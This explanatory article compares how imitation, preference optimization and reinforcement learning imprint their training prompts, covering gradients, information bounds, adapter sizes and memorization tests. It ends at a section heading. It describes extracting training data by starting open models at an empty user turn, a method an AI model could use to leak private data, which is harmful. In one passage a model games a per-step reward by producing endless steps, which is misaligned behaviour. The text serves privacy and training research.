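# How strongly reinforcement learning imprints its training prompts, compared with supervised imitation and preference optimization

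## How imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning use a training prompt

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it to predict a very large body of text, then post-train it on much smaller collections of prompts so that it follows instructions and solves problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by people or other models. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which counts as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward determines whether they become more or less likely. Some recipes use all three methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, describes a recipe that applies imitation first, then preference optimization,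 then reinforcement learning.

All three methods change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An imprint here means any information about a particular training input that any test can recover from the trained weights. The size of an imprint matters because preference data can contain users' private text, and because good prompt sets for reinforcement learning are expensive and often secret, so their owners may want to know whether someone else trained on them. Most of the disagreement about imprints traces back to what the training file contains, what the model writes itself, and which tokens the update acts on.

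### One problem in four training sets

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the public training set of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that learned maths by reinforcement learning. The exercise is to find the quotient of $(3z^4 - 4z^3 + 5z^2 - 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z)$, and the answer is $z^3 - 2z^2 + 3z - \frac{17}{3}$.

For SFT, the dataset holds the exercise together with a complete worked solution, perhaps several hundred tokens of long division. A person or another model wrote that solution, and the model in training writes nothing. The same exercise may come round many times. Olmo 3 keeps sixteen solutions per problem from one large maths collection and goes through the whole set twice, so a single problem can pass through the model 32 times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, gives the SFT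 gradient, which can be written as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{|o|}}{|o|}\right], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{J}$ for the quantity that training increases. The question is $q$, the stored solution is $o$, and $|o|$ is the solution's length in tokens. $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the solution's $t$-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the expression after it fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Each $g_t$ is the gradient that makes the $t$-th token more likely, and the fraction averages these gradients over the solution, so training pushes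 up the probability of the stored token at every position.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a prompt with two responses. For the polynomial, the chosen response might be a correct long division and the rejected one a division with a slipped sign. In the standard procedure of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a copy of the model from before this stage writes both responses and people label them. Developers often reuse existing pairs instead. Either way the pairs sit in a file before training starts, and the model generates nothing while it trains. The loss for one pair is

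$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-\mid q)}\right)$$

where $o^+$ is the chosen response, $o^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen earlier copy (the reference model), $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how closely training holds the model to the reference. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. Both stored texts therefore receive a gradient, in opposite directions.

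Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can start from the same pairs but uses them indirectly. Developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs to score responses. Then they show the language model only the prompt. The model writes its own long division, the reward model scores it, and a policy gradient method such as PPO makes that text more or less likely according to the score. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) points out that this last step discards the stored responses. A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model, which keeps it from drifting towards text that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

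Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use a reward model. The dataset contains the exercise and its final answer, here the quotient, without the long division or any other reasoning. A program compares the model's final answer with the one in the dataset. In *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and −1 otherwise. Its dataset has about 17,000 prompts, each paired with an integer because integers are easy to check. Where the original answer was not an integer, a language model rewrote the question so that it would be. The polynomial exercise would have needed this rewriting. A training prompt may therefore not match any text on the web.

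### The gradient in reinforcement learning

GRPO, a common choice for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each sampled response is a rollout. With one update per batch of rollouts, which lets a clipping rule drop out of the formula, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{c_{i,1}\,g_{i,1} + \dots + c_{i,|o_i|}\,g_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}\right], \qquad c_{i,t} = \hat{A}_{i,t} + \beta\,(\rho_{i,t} - 1)$$

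$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout and $r_i$ is its reward. $g_{i,t}$ is the push from the SFT formula, now for the $t$-th token of that rollout, and $c_{i,t}$ is the coefficient that multiplies it. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the reference model gives the token, divided by the probability that the model in training gives it. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is now over prompts from the dataset and rollouts that the model has just generated. $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a mistake. The term with $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. If the model now gives a token twice the probability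 that the reference model gives it, the ratio is one half and the term is $-\beta/2$, which mildly pulls the model back toward the reference. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04. *DAPO* drops the term, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

Suppose the model tries the polynomial 16 times, the group size in *DAPO*, and gets it right 4 times. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 had succeeded, its advantage would have been about 3.87, because rarer successes get more weight.

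*DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO all multiply the gradient of a response token's log-probability by a coefficient. They differ in where the response comes from and how they compute the coefficient. SFT always uses a coefficient of 1 and trains on the same text each time a record is repeated. In GRPO the coefficient can be negative, and the model generates sixteen new long divisions when the polynomial prompt is repeated.

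That contrast can weaken in practice. *DAPO* reports that in initial runs with plain PPO and GRPO, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed quickly, until the rollouts for some prompts were nearly identical. For those prompts, the model has something close to a fixed target, which it generated itself.

| Method | Stored in the dataset | Written by the model during training | Tokens that receive a gradient | Form in which the judgment arrives |
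|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompt, one full response | Nothing | The stored response | Someone's choice of that response |
| DPO | Prompt, chosen and rejected responses | Nothing | Both stored responses | The label on the pair |
| RLHF | Prompt; the pairs go to the reward model | Rollouts | The rollouts | A score from the reward model |
| RLVR | Prompt, answer key | Rollouts | The rollouts | Pass or fail |

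### The prompt is context, never a target

None of these sums runs over the tokens of $q$. The question appears only to the right of the bar, as text the model has already read. An engineer can include prompt tokens in an SFT loss, but the standard objectives leave them out, so neither imitation nor reinforcement learning directly raises the probability that the model will generate the polynomial exercise unprompted.

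An imprint of the prompt must therefore arise through the response tokens that depend on it. This can happen in two ways. First, the network processes the prompt to predict each response token, and the gradient runs back through that processing, so the same solution after a different question would change the weights differently. Second, responses often repeat the question, and the repeated tokens receive a gradient because they belong to the response. In the sample that Barbero and colleagues print, for example, the solution opens by restating the whole division. But this trains the model to copy a formula it can see, which is very different from reciting it without a prompt, so repetition may explain only part of what later sections report.

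### When a prompt contributes nothing

If all sixteen rollouts reach the right quotient, or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the polynomial problem adds nothing to the update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that prompts the model never solves supply no gradient under GRPO or the related methods REINFORCE and RLOO. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with perfect scores keeps growing during training, so it discards prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Olmo 3* also removes such groups, and it does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

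There are two exceptions. First, the KL term can remain when the advantage is zero, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes, but it pulls the model towards the reference model and has nothing to do with the answer. Second, PPO normally takes its baseline from a learned estimate of future reward, so identical rewards give a zero advantage only where that estimate is exactly right.

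A prompt can thus stay in an RLVR training set for the whole run and barely change the weights. In SFT, the gradient fades only as the model comes to predict each token of the stored solution with near certainty, which is close to memorizing it. In GRPO, the reward part of the gradient fades once the model reliably solves the problem, whatever words it uses.

### Three things that training could imprint

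The prompt, the response text and the judgment affect the weights in different ways. Every method uses the polynomial exercise as context. SFT and DPO use the text of a long division, word for word, as a target. RLHF and RLVR train only on long divisions the model wrote itself, and so was already able to produce.

The judgment carries the least information of the three. In DPO it determines which of two texts the update favours. In RLHF the reward model turns it into a number, and in RLVR it is a pass or a fail. The answer key is never a training target in RLVR, so RLVR can teach the quotient $z^3 - 2z^2 + 3z - \frac{17}{3}$ only if the model produces it in some rollout.

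Evidence that a model retains the prompt, the response text or the preference judgment does not carry over to the other two. A model that recites an exercise may not reveal someone's solution to it. Someone who plants false labels in preference data only needs the model to learn the judgment. A programmer whose code was used as a preferred response has reason to worry that the model will reproduce the response text.

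### How researchers test for an imprint

Regurgitation means that a model outputs its training text. Barbero and colleagues give a model only the markers that open a user's turn in its chat format, and the model continues by inventing a user's question and often an answer. Models normally meet those markers only in post-training, so the output tends to resemble post-training data. The researchers then look for the closest training example. The strict way to compare them is by string. Normalized Levenshtein similarity counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. A common rule counts anything above 0.9 as memorized, but it misses some obvious cases. One model reproduced a multiple-choice question about $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$ with the right answer and nearly the same explanation, but the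 wrong options were different and the similarity was 0.699.

Regurgitation by meaning compares embeddings instead of characters. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists shows how close the texts are in meaning. The same multiple-choice question scores 0.986 on this measure, above the 0.95 threshold that Barbero and colleagues set after reading samples by hand. This is the better test of whether useful training data can leak, but it is a weaker test of memory, because two exercises built on the same template can score high and because it includes no comparison with a model that never saw the data.

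Counterfactual memorization makes that missing comparison by using a control model that never trained on the example. Pappu and colleagues split a training example into a prompt and a target, give the prompt to both the trained model and the control, and take each model's most likely continuation. The example counts as memorized if the trained model's continuation is within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the target and the control's is not. This excludes targets that a competent model could guess without seeing the example, such as the closing bracket after `range(10`. Training a new control for each example would take too much compute, so they use one control model that saw none of the test data. The definition requires a stored target, which SFT and preference data have. An RLVR record has only a short answer key, so a researcher would have to split the question into a prompt and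 a target.

In membership inference, a tester guesses whether an example was in the training data, and the model doesn't have to output anything recognizable. As *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the tester computes a score for each example and labels it a member if the score passes a threshold. The tester scores a question with its answer for SFT, a prompt with both responses for preference data, and the bare prompt for RLVR.

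Two numbers describe how well such a test works. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is the share of training examples the test catches when its threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag only one unused example in a thousand. An accuser needs this second number to be high, and a test with a good AUC can still score poorly on it. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's success rate on a prompt ranks training prompts fairly well overall but is almost useless at the strict threshold, because easy problems that the model never trained on also get top scores.

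### Three views of the imprint

One view is that reinforcement learning can imprint very little, because the reward for a long rollout provides only about one bit of information, while imitation provides information with every token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues this from theory and experiment, and Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a related case. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents the argument, then asks why reinforcement learning works anyway.

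Barbero and colleagues argue that models still store their prompts during reinforcement learning, because Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced the polynomial exercise word for word. Liu and colleagues support the weaker claim that training on a prompt changes the model's behaviour on that prompt enough for an auditor to notice.

Pappu et al. and Feng et al. argue that how strongly a method imprints its training data depends on whether the final model's loss contains a fixed target text. By this criterion, DPO and its variant IPO belong with imitation. RLHF leaves a fainter trace of the same preference pairs because only the reward model trains on them.

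## The case that rewards carry too little information to imprint much

This argument began with a practical question about the cost of training. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

$\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that together form the adapter. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192. In September 2025, John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, and colleagues at Thinking Machines concluded that such a small adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning when it covers all the layers and can hold the information that training supplies. To apply this rule, they had to estimate how much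 information each training method supplies.

### Counting the bits

In imitation, a token carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. That is 0 bits for a token the model was certain of, 1 bit for one it gave an even chance, and about 10 bits for one it gave a chance of one in a thousand. The sum over the first pass through a dataset is the length of a code from which someone with the model could rebuild the dataset, so the sum is an upper bound on what the model must store to memorize the data. Thinking Machines put the usual figure at around 1 bit per token, so a 500-token solution to the polynomial exercise would supply up to about 500 bits. They add that this count overestimates what a model needs to learn the general pattern.

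A policy gradient works with text that the model wrote itself. Let $R$ be the reward function, which the model doesn't know. The update from one rollout $\tau$ is $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$, where $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the rollout more likely and $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage. Anyone could compute $S$ without seeing a reward, so only the advantage depends on $R$:

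$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; I(\text{Adv}; R \mid S, \text{history}) \;\le\; H(\text{Adv}) \;\lesssim\; \log_2 B$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits in an outcome, and $B$ is the number of different values the advantage can take. If the advantage can take two values, the limit is 1 bit, regardless of rollout length or model size. GRPO's advantage can take more values because it depends on the whole group, but sixteen pass-or-fail rewards still carry at most 16 bits in total. The inequality limits what the update reveals about the reward function. Whether it also limits information about the prompts is a separate question.

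Rewards supply little information in total. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter has room for some 6 million bits, almost 19 times what the rewards could supply. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That is 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, which would fit even in the rank-1 adapter for the much smaller Llama model.

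For comparison, imitating one 500-token solution to each of the 10,000 problems would supply about 5 million bits in a single pass. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap by sampling each problem many times, but this requires generating and processing far more text. With rollouts of thousands of tokens, it provides roughly a thousandth as much information per token as imitation.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

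One bit per episode is a ceiling, and training reaches it only when the model succeeds half the time. If the success rate is $p$, a pass-or-fail reward supplies on average

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. The two terms are the surprise of a success and the surprise of a failure, weighted by how often each occurs.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
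|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

When the model solves the polynomial in 4 of 16 attempts, the 16 rewards together carry about 13 bits of information. If the model in the 10,000-problem experiment had succeeded 10% of the time throughout, the total would have been about 150,000 bits instead of 320,000.

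A rare success carries much more than one bit, but this doesn't raise the total for a run, because the average per rollout already includes it. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, and GRPO gives it a larger advantage, so a single successful rollout can move the model a good deal. The model needs about 100 rollouts to find one, however, and the 99 failures carry only 1.4 bits between them. The average is therefore 0.08 bits per rollout.

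When a model rarely succeeds, imitation supplies much more information than rewards do. Suppose the right answer is a single token and the model gives it one chance in 100,000. Showing the model that token supplies 16.6 bits, whereas grading the model's own guess supplies about 0.0002 bits on average. The two methods supply equal information at a success rate of 50%, and above that a reward supplies slightly more per sample. This is one reason developers apply reinforcement learning to models that imitation has already made fairly competent.

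*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a word-categorization task in which exact matches were too rare to learn from. A reward that required an exact match stayed essentially at zero through 100,000 episodes, while a graded reward, which gave partial credit for answers close in meaning, rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post by one person, isolates the effect in a toy experiment. Its successful runs trained a small network, not a language model, to memorize a random number between 1 and $N$. With the number as a label, the network needed 2 episodes regardless of $N$. With only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, it needed 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$, so the number of episodes grew almost in proportion to $N$.

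The post explains this by assuming 1 bit per episode, but $H(p)$ fits much better. Identifying one number in 100 takes 6.6 bits, so 7 episodes would have been enough at 1 bit each. With a 1% chance of success, $H(p)$ is 0.08 bits per episode, which implies about 80 episodes, the right order of magnitude. The language-model version of the experiment failed, with only 3 of 120 runs converging, so the post illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about language models.

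### The same count per unit of compute

Toby Ord uses the bit count to argue about the cost of training in the Oxford AIGI essay, which compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, which is imitation on a huge scale. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most about 16 bits. A model that uses only each token's frequency would need about 11 bits. For most of pretraining the figure is closer to 3 bits, because a good model can predict most text fairly well.

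DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American maths competition, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. A pass or fail at the end therefore supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million output tokens, so the result supplies less than 1 bit per million. Overall, he estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

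Ord also notes that the essay's numbers are upper limits, and that a higher limit does not guarantee that a model learns more. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly ever does. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still teach a narrow skill in great depth, but that the model learns a narrower range of skills. Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Neither piece addresses what a model retains of its training prompts.

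### How small an adapter can be

If rewards supply few bits, reinforcement learning should work with adapters that are too small for imitation. Thinking Machines tested this with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each. For imitation, they made one pass over the instruction-following dataset Tulu 3 and part of the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3, and measured how well the models predicted the text. High-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

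For reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K, rewarding correct answers. They avoided Qwen models for these runs because Qwen's pretraining data already improves its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder problem set, and found almost identical learning curves across ranks.

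This result is consistent with the estimate of 320,000 bits, but a rank-1 adapter has room for about 6 million, so the experiment would have come out the same if training had supplied ten times as much. The match also depends on the set-up. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA at sufficiently high ranks can suddenly collapse when GRPO makes a fixed number of passes over the data, and attributes the difference from Schulman's result to the combined effect of batch size, training length, learning-rate schedule and other details. Because these failures came at high rank, they show that accuracy can depend on rank for reasons unrelated to storage, and they don't suggest that reinforcement learning needs more capacity.

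A far tighter test comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank 1, so they built a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^\top$$

$\Delta W$ is the adapter's correction to a weight matrix $W$. $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of $W$, and $P_1$ to $P_u$ are random matrices. Training keeps all of these fixed and changes only the $u$ coefficients $v_1$ to $v_u$, which different layers can share. With 13 coefficients at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

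In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the 7,500 word problems of GSM8K, with three passes and four rollouts per problem. The untrained model scored 76%. Reinforcement learning raised that to 91% by training 13 parameters and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The rewards for the 90,000 rollouts could have supplied at most one bit each, so most of the information they did supply was not needed for the gain.

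Much of the 15-point gain may come from adjusting to a particular prompt or answer format, because in another set of results in the same paper the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters. On the average of six maths benchmarks, 13 parameters took the model from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning (55.2%), which is still remarkable for 26 bytes. All the tasks were maths, and Llama models responded much less than Qwen, barely improving with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also note that their SFT runs imitated solutions from outside the model, and that imitating the model's own solutions might go differently.

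*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) went further by training without gradients. Its method tries values for the TinyLoRA coefficients, counts how many problems in a random batch the adapted model solves, and fits a statistical model to the counts to choose the next values. The search receives only these counts, and no gradient passes through a prompt or a rollout. Across 10 models and 2,098 training runs, including the GRPO comparisons, the search matched or exceeded GRPO's gains at four or fewer parameters.

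They also had the search maximize accuracy when the model always outputs its most likely token. On the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search overtook GRPO's final score after about 2,000 completions on average, while GRPO used about 101,000. Two thousand pass/fail results contain at most 2,000 bits. So for adapters this small, the search can produce the improvement from the counts alone, without using the text of the rollouts. An ordinary GRPO run, however, computes gradients from that text and updates far more weights.

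### Denser rewards

The one-bit limit assumes a single pass-or-fail reward per episode, but developers can give more informative rewards. They can score partial success, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. They can also use process rewards, which grade each step of the reasoning. Thinking Machines says its estimate may apply only to policy gradients, because an algorithm that learns to predict its surroundings could take in much more information from each episode.

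On-policy distillation gives the densest feedback of these. The student model writes a rollout, as in reinforcement learning, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it, so the number of bits grows with the length of the rollout. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute.

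If the amount of information in the rewards determined how large an adapter training needs, denser rewards should need higher ranks. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project. The project used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token, at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, for a total of 54 runs. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with all three rewards. With one reward per answer, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%. With one per token, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. With one per step, they reached similar peak scores, then fell to zero when the model learned to produce endless steps and no answer.

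If rank 1 is enough even when every token has its own reward, its success with sparse rewards is poor evidence that sparse rewards carry little information. Gernitis concludes that the training dynamics determine the rank a run needs. However, the test measured accuracy on only 100 problems, which leaves about 5 points of noise, and each run had only 1,600 rollouts, which may have been too few to fill a rank-1 adapter even with a reward on every token. The TinyLoRA comparison is stronger evidence that rewards carry little information, because imitation ran into difficulty at that adapter size and reinforcement learning did not.

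### Why a few bits can be enough

Even if rewards supply little information, reinforcement learning improves models quickly, probably because nearly all of that information concerns the task. Next-token prediction supplies far more information, but most of it is about wording, formatting and other details that do not affect whether the answer is right.

Morris and colleagues give a version of this explanation. Across many rollouts, the features that help solve a problem correlate with high reward, so their effects on the weights add up. Irrelevant features appear in good and bad rollouts alike, so their effects tend to cancel. Imitating one stored solution provides no signal to separate the two kinds of feature, so the model has to learn both. On this account, imitation preserves details of a particular training text that reinforcement learning averages out.

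The explanation works only if the model is already close to being able to do the task. A few hundred bits can't contain the rules of arithmetic, but they might be enough to make a model that knows arithmetic write longer and more careful solutions. Morris and colleagues suspect this is what happened when they trained 13 parameters. Learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards can supply.

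### From few bits to a small imprint

Most people who make the bit-counting argument use it to explain something other than imprints. Schulman and colleagues wanted to know how large an adapter to use, and Ord how much compute reinforcement learning takes. The evidence is less direct for the further claim that reinforcement learning must therefore leave little trace of its training data.

The 13-parameter adapter comes closest to setting a hard limit on the imprint. It is 208 bits in size, so it can hold at most that much information about its training data, or less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 problems. No one could recover the text of the problem set from it. An SFT adapter of the same size has the same limit, but the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot without leaving a large imprint. It doesn't show what an ordinary run stores, because such a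 run updates millions or billions of parameters even though 13 could have been enough.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the intuition into a theorem about overfitting. If someone can describe the change in the weights in $C$ bits, and training used $m$ prompts, then with high probability the model's accuracy on new prompts from the same source falls below its accuracy on the training prompts by at most a little more than

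$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

for a pass-or-fail reward. With 8,000 bits and 450,000 prompts, this comes to about 8 percentage points. A model that had only memorized its training problems would show a much larger drop, so a short enough description rules that out.

Standard LoRA updates are too long for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model by reinforcement learning with a rank-64 adapter, used on-policy distillation to transfer its skill to a TinyLoRA student, and rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the original model's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible. In maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy guaranteed on new prompts was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

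So most of what reinforcement learning taught in these four areas fits into a very small update that demonstrably generalizes. But the guarantee applies to the student, and the original model could have retained details of its prompts that distillation dropped. The guarantee also only limits the drop in accuracy on new prompts. A model could still behave slightly differently on prompts it has seen, and that difference may be enough for a membership test.

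Rewards can carry enough information for some memorization. In the experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts each, they could supply up to 32 bits per problem. That is far too little to convey someone else's 500-token solution, which would take 500 bits at 1 bit per token. It is plenty for a short final answer, since picking out one whole number below 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Thinking Machines Lab say that repeated reinforcement learning on the same prompt often leads to "simple memorization of the final answer", especially in large models. When they instead used on-policy distillation on a single maths prompt for 20 steps, with 5,120 rollouts in total, the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME. The dense feedback supplied far more bits about that prompt's rollouts, and much of what the student learned from them was general skill.

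## The case that reinforcement learning does store its prompts

The main evidence that reinforcement learning stores its prompts comes from Barbero and colleagues, who found that Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, given no question, wrote out a polynomial exercise from its training set word for word, worked through the division and reached the right quotient. They call this counterintuitive. The bit count gives no reason to expect it, since the reward does not contain the question and the loss does not train the model to produce it. How much the result proves depends on what the model already knew before reinforcement learning began.

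### Letting the model write the user's turn

Starting a model at an empty user turn requires control over the exact text it continues, which only open models give. The provider of a closed model adds the turn markers itself, so an attacker would have to find some input that the model treats as a marker. Magpie, an earlier technique, used the same trick to produce synthetic training data, and its developers suspected that some of the output was real training data. Barbero and colleagues tested that suspicion against published training data.

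Barbero and colleagues began with imitation, using OLMo 2 13B. The Allen Institute for AI has published the model's full training data, including 939,344 question-and-answer pairs for SFT. Across 1,000 samples started with the opening of a user's turn, the average similarity in meaning between a sample and its nearest training record was 0.892. Across another 1,000 started with only the marker that begins any document, it was 0.857. The user-turn markers do pull the model towards its post-training data, but the baseline is already high, and a score at that level doesn't require a close match. One sample printed with a score of 0.85 is a question about the number of days between two dates, and its nearest training record is a problem about how long a professor spends marking.

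The threshold of 0.95 leaves such pairs out. Barbero and colleagues drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and found far more matches above this threshold than string matching had found. The match rate had looked negligible under string matching, which they estimate undercounts by at least a factor of ten.

### What a match in meaning counts

String matching clearly causes some of the misses. OLMo 2 reproduced a question about a man who borrows money at 12% simple interest and owes 5,400 rupees in interest after three years, then gave the answer, 15,000. The training record has almost the same question, followed by five answer options and some reasoning. Those extra lines lower the string similarity to 0.43, although the similarity in meaning is 0.97. String scores also fall as samples get longer, regardless of their content.

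Other pairs above the threshold have much less in common. In one sample, Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the training record, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. The pair scores 0.95 even though the answers differ. Another pair scores 0.97 because the task in both is to round a list of integers to the nearest power of 2, although the two lists have no number in common. A third sample contains several linear equations and the same odd phrasing as the training record, including "Solve this plz" and a row of plus signs, but every equation is different.

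That third sample is good evidence that the model trained on data of this kind, since hardly anyone would invent that phrasing. It does little to show that the model stored any particular record, yet it counts towards the tenfold figure as much as a near-exact copy does. A sample can also score highly when its answer differs from the one in the training record. One sample repeats a question about successive discounts on saris word for word and scores 0.98, but gives the answer as 324 instead of 342.

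When Barbero and colleagues searched the million samples for the best match to each training record, they also found that some records had much closer matches than others. Matches were closer if similar text had appeared in earlier training stages, or if the training set contained many versions of the same problem. So even in SFT, where the loss targets a fixed text, what a model recites depends partly on its earlier training.

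To test whether the samples were useful, they trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them, after filtering with Google's Gemini 2.5, and compared it with a copy trained on the original data. The model trained on samples averaged 49.7% across eight benchmarks, against 50.9% for the other. It did better on the word problems of GSM8K (78.5% against 73.8%) but much worse on an instruction-following test (50.3% against 66.2%).

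### What Open-Reasoner-Zero recited

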